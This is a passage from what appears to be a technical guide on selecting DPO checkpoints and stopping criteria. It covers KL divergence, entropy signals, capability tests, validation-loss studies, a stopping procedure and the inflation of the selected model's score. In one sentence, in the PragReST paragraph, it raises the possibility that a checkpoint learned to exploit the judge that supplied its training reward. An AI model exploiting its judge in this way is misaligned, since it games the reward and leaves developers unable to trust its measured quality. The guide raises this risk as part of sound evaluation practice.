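This also keeps the estimate from going negative. But if the policy generates an answer with a log-probability of −150 that the reference model scores at −140, the ratio is about 22,000, and that one answer dominates the average. In the film-review test, this estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem could be common after DPO, which lowers the probability of answers that are likely under the reference model.

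#### Why there is no universal limit

A KL limit from one run can be wrong for another, even when KL divergence is estimated precisely in both. Rafailov and colleagues found that their 1B model reached much higher KL divergence than larger models with the same settings. IPO generally reached lower KL divergence than DPO at the same beta. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that variants of DPO trace different curves of performance against KL divergence, so models with the same KL divergence can differ in quality.

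Total KL divergence also depends on answer length, because it is summed over tokens. At an average of 0.05 per token, the total is 4 for an 80-token answer and 15 for a 300-token answer. If answers get longer during training, the total rises even when the per-token divergence stays the same. Logging both figures helps show whether a rise in the total comes from longer answers.

The deeper limitation is that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of whether it has improved. In the example with three possible answers, the poor policy at checkpoint 2 has a KL divergence of 0.61 from the starting policy and an expected quality of 0.10. The alternative policy with the same margin has a KL divergence of 0.82 and an expected quality of 0.90. A KL limit of 0.7 would therefore allow the poor policy and exclude the good one.

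KL divergence is still useful for comparing checkpoints from similar runs. If a developer has already measured where the win rate peaked for one model, dataset and loss, the KL divergence at that point is a reasonable guide to when a repeat run needs closer checking.

### The distribution over next tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two warnings based on the ten tokens that the policy considers likeliest at each position. One is a change in how evenly the probability is spread among them, measured by entropy:

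$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2p_i$$

The other signal is a fall in their total probability. Both signals come from distributions the model already computes when it writes an answer, so measuring them requires no judge or reference model.

The table shows four imaginary distributions. For simplicity, the second to tenth tokens always have equal probabilities.

| Stage | Likeliest token | Each of the next nine | Total for the top ten | Entropy |
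|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.73 |
| Entropy still rising | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.44 |
| After a reversal | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Probability leaving the top ten | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 2.69 |

#### Entropy reversal under DPO and IPO

With DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a decline in the probability of the chosen answers' tokens, which dominate at first. As these tokens lose probability, plausible alternatives become about as likely and the output becomes more varied, which helps on open-ended prompts. Eventually the chosen tokens become less likely than the alternatives, and the policy concentrates on other tokens that people may not want.

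This fits the squeezing effect that Mouiche and Bahi measured, in which DPO made the model's most likely outputs even more likely. Shi and colleagues also counted distinct word sequences across the policy's outputs, but that count kept rising after entropy had started to fall, so a measure of variety across whole answers would have missed this change.

#### Loss of probability under the hinge loss

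In the hinge-loss runs, performance got worse even though entropy kept rising, so watching only for falling entropy would have missed the failure. The ten most likely tokens lost total probability, so the policy became more likely to pick a token from outside the top ten, which can produce random text or a sudden switch of language.

#### Turning the warnings into a rule

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the task. A request for a random number between 0 and 10 needs a broad distribution, while a factual question often does not. A fixed threshold can also trigger too early. In the imaginary example, entropy starts at 1.73, so a threshold of 2 would be met before training began. Stopping after a sustained fall from the highest value so far would avoid this. The scale also needs checking, because Shi and colleagues describe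 the maximum entropy as 1, but their formula gives 3.32 for ten equally likely tokens.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats Shi and colleagues' finding, but no later study appears to have tested either warning independently.

The nearest recent example, from a project not presented as DPO, used entropy to rule out a checkpoint. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trained an editor model to help coding agents. In one run, the checkpoint at step 60 solved the most validation problems, 52.5% of 99, but its entropy had collapsed to 0.066, compared with about 0.45 to 0.59 at earlier checkpoints. The team therefore rejected it and kept one that solved 49.5%, only three problems fewer. The rejection was a precaution and doesn't establish that the step-60 checkpoint was worse.

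### Capability checks

A capability check tests whether the policy can still do things that the preference pairs don't cover. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so a developer can compare the log-probabilities of the options without generating text or paying a judge.

In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) measured both capabilities and win rates over five epochs of DPO. They trained four models, with three values of beta for each. For capabilities, they averaged accuracy over ten tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. For win rates, they compared each policy with its starting model, corrected for answer length and averaged the results from two judges.

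| Model | Accuracy at its peak | Win rate at that point | Win rate at its peak | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.1% | 6.2% | 16.3% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6% | 57.1% | 71.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 46.6% | 51.5% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 57.4% |

The best choice depends on the model and its intended use. With the 360M model, a developer who wants a better chat assistant might accept a loss of 1.6 points in accuracy for a win rate almost 15 points higher. With the 8B model, moving to the win-rate peak lowers accuracy by about as much but raises the win rate by only half a point, well within the noise. The 1B model loses almost 4 points of accuracy to reach a win rate barely above 50%, and the 135M model never comes close to matching its starting point. There is a good case for not using a DPO checkpoint of either model.

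The two peaks for a model can come from different values of beta as well as different epochs, so the table doesn't always compare checkpoints from the same run. Each peak is also probably a little too high, because it is the best of many results.

Najafi and Fyshe's results also show a problem with using reward accuracy for tuning. Held-out reward accuracy, which they used to choose the settings, favoured a beta of 0.01 for every model. With that beta, the 1B model's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% during training, while with a beta of 0.05 it ended at about 51%. The 360M model, also at a beta of 0.01, reached its best win rate of 71.8% after one epoch, then fell to 53.2% by the fifth.

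A developer can use capabilities as a stopping criterion by setting a minimum score and considering only checkpoints above it. If the minimum is 2 points below the best accuracy, the checkpoint with the highest win rate qualifies for the 360M and 8B models but not for the 1B model. The minimum should reflect how much the skill matters to users and how noisy the benchmark is.

An average over ten tests can hide a large loss, because a 10-point drop on one of them lowers the average by only one point. Each test should therefore have its own score, and the set should include the tasks that users depend on.

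DPO doesn't always cause capability losses. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, stayed stable or improved slightly under DPO but declined steadily during supervised fine-tuning. Capability scores can rule out a checkpoint, but they can't identify the best one because stable scores don't show that training is helping.

### Direct task success

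When software can check the result of a task, success on that task is a better signal than any of those that take less compute to measure. The software can run a program's tests, compare an answer with a known solution, or check whether an agent changed the right booking.

Running whole tasks can also reveal failures that metrics on dataset pairs miss. In an early version of the customer-service study, the agent was trained without the planning instructions it received in use, and its average task reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Metrics computed on the training prompts would have missed this mismatch because those prompts lacked the instructions. In the final version, about half of the telecom runs used up their 50 steps before the agent took any action. The preference pairs compared actions at points where two attempts diverged, so they provided little training signal for correcting runs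 in which the agent never acted.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained agents to answer questions about images using search tools. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the agents used about 21,000 tokens per question, so one pass through all 1,101 test questions would take about 23 million tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that training and evaluating every checkpoint nearly exhausted their computing budget.

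Task success is noisy too. A success rate of 34% on 375 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The customer-service agent's reward, averaged over three rounds of evaluation, rose by only 1.7 points after DPO, from 0.338 to 0.355. The researcher also used the same tasks to choose the best of 16 configurations, so a fair estimate of that configuration's success rate requires different tasks.

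## How to choose a checkpoint in practice

The signals covered so far can rule out a checkpoint, but only judging its answers or testing it on tasks can show that it is good. Developers differ widely in how much of this testing they do before choosing a checkpoint.

### What developers use now

Together AI, a cloud service for training and running open models, can stop a DPO job when the validation loss stops improving. The user sets a patience, which is the number of evaluations in a row that may pass without a new lowest loss. At that limit, the service ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and refunds the unused steps. In an example with a patience of 2, the loss is lowest at step 48, so the job stops at step 72 of 120 and the user gets the step-48 model. This method is a slower version of Prechelt's recipe. Stopping early saves money, but the saved checkpoint is a good choice only if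 a lower DPO loss means better answers.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, kept the checkpoint with the highest reward accuracy on held-out pairs, computed from log-probabilities divided by answer length. They broke ties by the gain in ranking accuracy and then by the mean margin. They wanted to estimate how much each of nine data sources contributed to training, which they did mostly with IPO. They used the trained models to score fixed answers rather than to write new ones, so reward accuracy suits their purpose much better than it suits a chatbot.

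Larger open-model projects rely mainly on benchmarks. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) name Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 among the recipes that often use a fixed set of capability tests to choose training settings. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers trained for one epoch with different learning rates and dataset sizes, then picked the candidates that scored best on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, instruction following and chat. They also asked each candidate a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. They consider early stopping important for preference tuning, but they controlled when training stopped through the number of training pairs.

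Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes similar experiments for SmolLM3, using a DPO variant called APO-zero. The best learning rates were about a tenth of the supervised fine-tuning rate. Dataset size mattered little between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, although scores with extended reasoning fell somewhat beyond 100,000. One learning rate looked best without extended reasoning, but mostly because of a single coding benchmark, so the team chose a lower rate.

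A beta of 0.1 gave the best results, and lower values made the model worse than its starting point. Over-optimisation is a more likely explanation than staying too close to the reference model, because a lower beta in the standard DPO objective lets the model move further from the reference. Hugging Face's playbook describes a lower beta as keeping the two models closer, and therefore concludes that fitting the preference data matters more than staying close to the reference model.

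Checkpoints can also be chosen by task accuracy. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to their visual search agents, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and selected by accuracy on development questions. They distrusted the loss because it had been an unreliable guide in their earlier supervised fine-tuning. There they trained on three versions of the data, and validation loss was lowest near step 600 for all three. Task accuracy was highest at step 600 for one version, but at the final step, 1,396, for the other two. They had the resources to test only four checkpoints per version, so accuracy may have peaked at steps they didn't test.

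### A large test of validation loss

Mahadik and colleagues tested how well validation loss works for choosing a DPO configuration. They used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They trained each model with nine combinations of learning rate (0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.000004) and beta (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Extra settings brought the main Qwen3 experiment to 70 configurations. Each run made one pass of 2,031 steps through about 259,000 preference pairs from a dataset built for Olmo 3, with a checkpoint every 200 steps.

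The evaluation covered eleven benchmarks. Four measured chat quality: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, length-controlled AlpacaEval and an Elo rating against models from Chatbot Arena. The other seven were static tests, which need no judge and mostly measure reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B judged the chat answers separately, and the main results use the Qwen scores.

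The choice of configuration mattered a lot. At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the worst configurations performed worse than the supervised model they started from.

To combine benchmarks, the group put each one on a common scale and averaged the results into a score $Z$. The regret of configuration $i$ is its distance from the best configuration for that model, as a share of the full range:

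$$\text{regret}_i=\frac{Z_{\max}-Z_i}{Z_{\max}-Z_{\min}}$$

Regret ranges from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst. If the best score is 1.2 and the worst is −1.3, a configuration scoring −0.35 has a regret of 0.62. Choosing the Qwen3 configuration with the lowest final validation loss gave the same mean regret, 0.62, on chat quality.

| Benchmarks | Mean regret | Pooled rank correlation with lower loss |
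|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Static | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All eleven | 0.53 | 0.14 |

If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5, so choosing by loss was probably no better than guessing. The chat figure averages only five models, and for the smallest one, the configuration with the lowest loss scored worst. Without that model, the average regret is still about 0.53.

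#### Results by model size

Part of the problem is that DPO losses at different betas are not directly comparable, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates within each beta, by validation loss and by reward accuracy on the training pairs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The first two columns of numbers compare those rankings with the ranking by final average over all eleven benchmarks. The third compares the ranking by that average after 600 steps, or about 30% of training, with the final ranking, and the last compares the two judges' chat rankings.

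| Qwen3 size | Lower validation loss | Training reward accuracy | Scores at 30% of training | The two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Reward accuracy ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models but was useless or misleading for the others. A likely reason is that a higher learning rate fits the training pairs more closely, which raises accuracy at every model size. The small models did best at high learning rates and the larger ones at lower rates, so accuracy would favour the right setting only for the small models. The group did not test this explanation and compared only a few learning rates at each beta.

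Validation loss did somewhat better in a preliminary search with a wider range of betas. With about 20 trials per model, choosing the one with the lowest loss gave a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. These runs started from different supervised models, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the main results. Still, validation loss may help to rule out very poor settings, but not to pick the best of the reasonable ones.

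#### Which evaluations agree

The chat benchmarks agreed with one another much more than the static ones did, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 compared with −0.10 to 0.27. Some disagreement among static tests is expected because they measure different skills. At 4 billion parameters, chat quality was best at a learning rate of 4e-7, while the static average was best at a rate five times higher, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

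Averaging several benchmarks is safer than relying on one. The two judges agreed closely on overall chat rankings except at 0.6 billion parameters, perhaps because the smallest model's answers were hard to tell apart. They agreed less reliably on single benchmarks, with a correlation of only 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval tended to reverse the order given by the other three chat benchmarks.

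#### What short runs can tell

Comparing settings early in the target model's training worked better than copying them from a smaller model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that led after 600 steps were also the best at the end. The best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were almost the worst for the larger model.

Early rankings can also be unstable. When the group repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking after about 20% of training had a correlation of 0.08 with the final ranking. After 30%, the correlation was 0.72. A short run works well for discarding weak configurations but is unreliable for choosing between close ones.

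#### What the experiment leaves open

Mahadik and colleagues measured validation loss only once per run, at or near the end, so their results concern choosing between configurations and do not show whether it can be used to pick a checkpoint within a run. They did not test held-out accuracy or track accuracy or margin against answer quality within a run. They trained each configuration with only one seed, so differences between configurations may be partly due to chance.

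Their public data has benchmark scores for every checkpoint but not the checkpoints themselves. Other researchers can use it to see when quality peaked in each run, but they would have to repeat the training to measure the held-out accuracy and margin at that point.

### A stopping procedure

No study has tested a complete stopping procedure for DPO, but the evidence supports a sensible one:

1. Before training, split the data by prompt. Set aside about 1,000 preference pairs for monitoring, 500 prompts for selection and another 500 for a final test.
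2. Write down how to choose the winner, including the lowest acceptable score on each important skill.
3. Finish the run and save about ten checkpoints, with some in the first quarter.
4. Use the training log and the monitoring pairs to find faults and remove unsuitable checkpoints.
5. Generate answers from four or five well-spaced checkpoints and have a judge compare them with the starting model's answers. Then test the neighbours of the best one.
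6. Remove any checkpoint that falls below the minimum on a skill that users need.
7. Compare the remaining leaders directly. If the judge cannot separate them, take the earlier one, which has usually moved less from the reference model.
8. Confirm the choice on the final prompts, using a second judge or people. If it does not beat the starting model, keep the starting model.

#### Keeping the data separate

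Splitting by prompt matters because one prompt can appear in several pairs. If some of those pairs are in the training set and others in the monitoring set, held-out accuracy will look too high.

Published work shows several ways to keep training, selection and final evaluation separate. Tamine and colleagues reserved 10% of their examples for the final evaluation and used a quarter of the rest to select checkpoints. Chen, Parker and colleagues tested the DPO model for Thomson on prompts they had not used for training or for choosing the data mixture. Separate prompts matter because a developer who tries twenty mixtures and keeps the best has fitted that choice to the prompts used to compare them.

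*PragReST* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to understand implied meaning, chose its checkpoint by a fixed rule. The researchers generated a new set of questions, tested every checkpoint on them, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. None of the questions appeared in the final benchmarks. However, the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the answers, so a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge could be selected, though the separate benchmarks provide a check on this.

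#### What the inexpensive metrics can catch

Accuracy, margin and loss are most useful for detecting faults:

- If the first loss is far from 0.693, the policy and the reference model probably differ.
- If training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy stays near 50%, the policy is probably memorising pairs.
- If held-out accuracy falls well below 50%, the labels in the two sets may point in opposite directions.
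- If the loss jumps or becomes infinite, the learning rate may be too high.
- If the chosen reward falls much faster than in earlier runs on the same data, someone should read the new answers.

If a script swaps the chosen and rejected answers throughout the dataset, the policy learns to prefer the worse answers, but loss, accuracy and margin all look normal. Reading twenty generated answers would probably reveal the mistake.

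Reward accuracy and preference margin can narrow the list of checkpoints a little. A checkpoint from the first few steps, with a margin still near zero, is unlikely to be the best. But higher accuracy at a later checkpoint isn't a reason to discard an earlier one, because the win rate may already have peaked by then.

#### An example

Suppose a run of 2,000 steps gives these results. The judge compares every checkpoint with the starting model, and the last column shows the largest drop on any capability test.

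| Step | Held-out accuracy | Validation loss | Win rate | Largest capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 68% | 0.61 | 61% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.59 | 62% | 1.4 points |
| 1,500 | 72% | 0.60 | 59% | 3.8 points |
| 2,000 | 73% | 0.61 | 57% | 4.1 points |

Choosing by reward accuracy would mean picking step 2,000. However, a developer who allows a drop of at most 2 points on any skill would reject steps 1,500 and 2,000. Step 1,000 leads step 500 by one point, which is within the noise on 500 prompts, so the developer should compare the two directly. If the win rate is close to 50%, step 500 is the better choice because it has lost less capability.

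The minimum scores should also depend on whether more training follows DPO. In *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6 but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.0 to 34.4. Later reinforcement learning raised IFBench to 47.6, so the temporary loss did little harm. If DPO is the last stage, no later training will recover such a loss.

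A model that will later be trained with reinforcement learning may also need a different selection metric. Chen, Parker and colleagues warn that a checkpoint can have a higher average reward but a lower best reward over many attempts, which makes it a worse starting point, so they tested Thomson with several attempts per prompt.

### How selection inflates the winner's score

When several checkpoints are compared, the highest measured win rate is usually above that checkpoint's true win rate, because a checkpoint can rank first partly through lucky measurement error. Suppose ten checkpoints all have true win rates of 50%. On 500 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.24 points. The highest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the top checkpoint looks about 3.4 points better than it is.

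The inflation is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because only the errors that differ between them affect which one scores highest. The table gives the expected inflation in percentage points. The last two columns assume shared prompts on which any two checkpoints get different results 20% or 10% of the time.

| Equally good checkpoints | Independent errors | 20% different | 10% different |
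|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Searching over configurations further inflates the best checkpoint's score. Ten checkpoints from each of 16 configurations give 160 candidates. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 6 points too high.

Selection is still worthwhile when the checkpoints really differ. Suppose the true win rates of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement errors are independent. With 500 prompts, the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate scores about 4.6 points above the average, but its true win rate is about 2.1 points above. With 2,000 prompts, the true advantage rises to about 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 under perfect measurement.

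Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the inflation caused by selection, because those prompts played no part in the choice. If the checkpoint scores 62% on the selection prompts and 59% on the final ones, the drop probably reflects only luck in the first score. If the developer then tries other checkpoints on the final prompts until one scores well, those prompts become a second selection set.

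Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a real peak should raise the scores of more than one of them. A single high score between two ordinary ones is more likely to be noise.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint differs from a shorter run

Most DPO runs change the learning rate during training. Mahadik and colleagues raised it to its peak over the first 10% of steps and then lowered it linearly to zero. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the same schedule for a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A checkpoint saved partway through such a run has not been trained on the final steps, when the learning rate is low.

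At step 600, a 2,000-step run has trained on the same number of pairs as a completed 600-step run with the same peak learning rate.

| | Step 600 of 2,000 | End of a 600-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Current learning rate | 78% of the peak | 0 |
| Sum of the learning rates so far | 456 times the peak | 300 times the peak |

The sum is a rough guide to how far training can move the weights. By that measure, the mid-run checkpoint is closer to the final checkpoint of a 910-step run than to that of a 600-step run. It is also likely to be noisier, because at a high learning rate each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Lowering the rate lets these fluctuations settle.

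If the win rate peaks at step 600, the developer can reasonably keep that checkpoint, which takes no further training, or train again with a schedule that ends sooner, perhaps with one run of 600 steps and another of 900, and compare the new models with the saved checkpoint. Varying the dataset size, as in *Olmo 3*, avoids the ambiguity as long as each run's schedule ends when its data runs out.

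A different learning-rate schedule would reduce the compute needed for the second option. In pretraining, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* held the learning rate constant after warm-up and lowered it to zero only over the last 10% of steps. If a DPO run used this schedule, a developer could resume from any checkpoint in the constant stage and add a short decay without repeating the earlier steps, provided the optimiser's internal state was saved along with the weights. The approach is plausible, but SmolLM3's pretraining doesn't establish that it works for DPO.

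The schedule also complicates comparisons between short runs. After 30% of training, a configuration with a high peak learning rate is still taking large, noisy steps and may improve more as the rate decays, so an early ranking could underrate it.

### What evaluation costs

Computing validation loss, accuracy and margin on 1,000 pairs takes one scoring pass over the 2,000 answers. The reference model's scores never change, so they only need to be computed once. Generating and judging answers takes much more work, but often less than training.

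The main Qwen3 experiment by Mahadik and colleagues used this much time on H100 processors:

| Qwen3 size | Runs | Training (GPU-hours) | Evaluation (GPU-hours) | Evaluation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 410 | 64% |
| 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 356 | 53% |
| 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 723 | 29% |
| 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 500 | 24% |
| 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 614 | 18% |

Evaluation took a smaller share of the compute for larger models, probably because judging takes about the same compute whatever the size of the policy. The project used 8,454 GPU-hours for training and 3,395 for evaluation, including the Llama and UltraFeedback runs.

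At 14 billion parameters, one training run took about 165 GPU-hours. Evaluating one checkpoint on all eleven benchmarks with both judges took roughly 3.3 GPU-hours, so evaluating ten would add about a fifth to the run's GPU time. Judging ten checkpoints on 500 prompts, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, would cost $140 at AlpacaEval's price of $14 per thousand comparisons. One human verdict on each of 500 final prompts would cost $150 at AlpacaEval's rate for people, though experts would charge more.

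Short runs can save far more compute than the extra evaluations use. Suppose a developer trains ten configurations for 30% of the schedule, tests them all, and finishes only the best three. Training then takes the equivalent of 5.1 full runs instead of 10. At 14 billion parameters, this saves about 800 GPU-hours and adds about 33 hours of early evaluation. But early rankings were least reliable at this size, so keeping four or five configurations would be safer.

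Reasoning models and agents take more compute to test because their answers are long. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluation used 10% to 20% of the compute while the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter model was being developed. Some tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and included 32 attempts at each question.

In repeated tests of the same model, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and 0.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A developer with a limited budget should repeat chat quality tests and test stable skills such as factual knowledge once.
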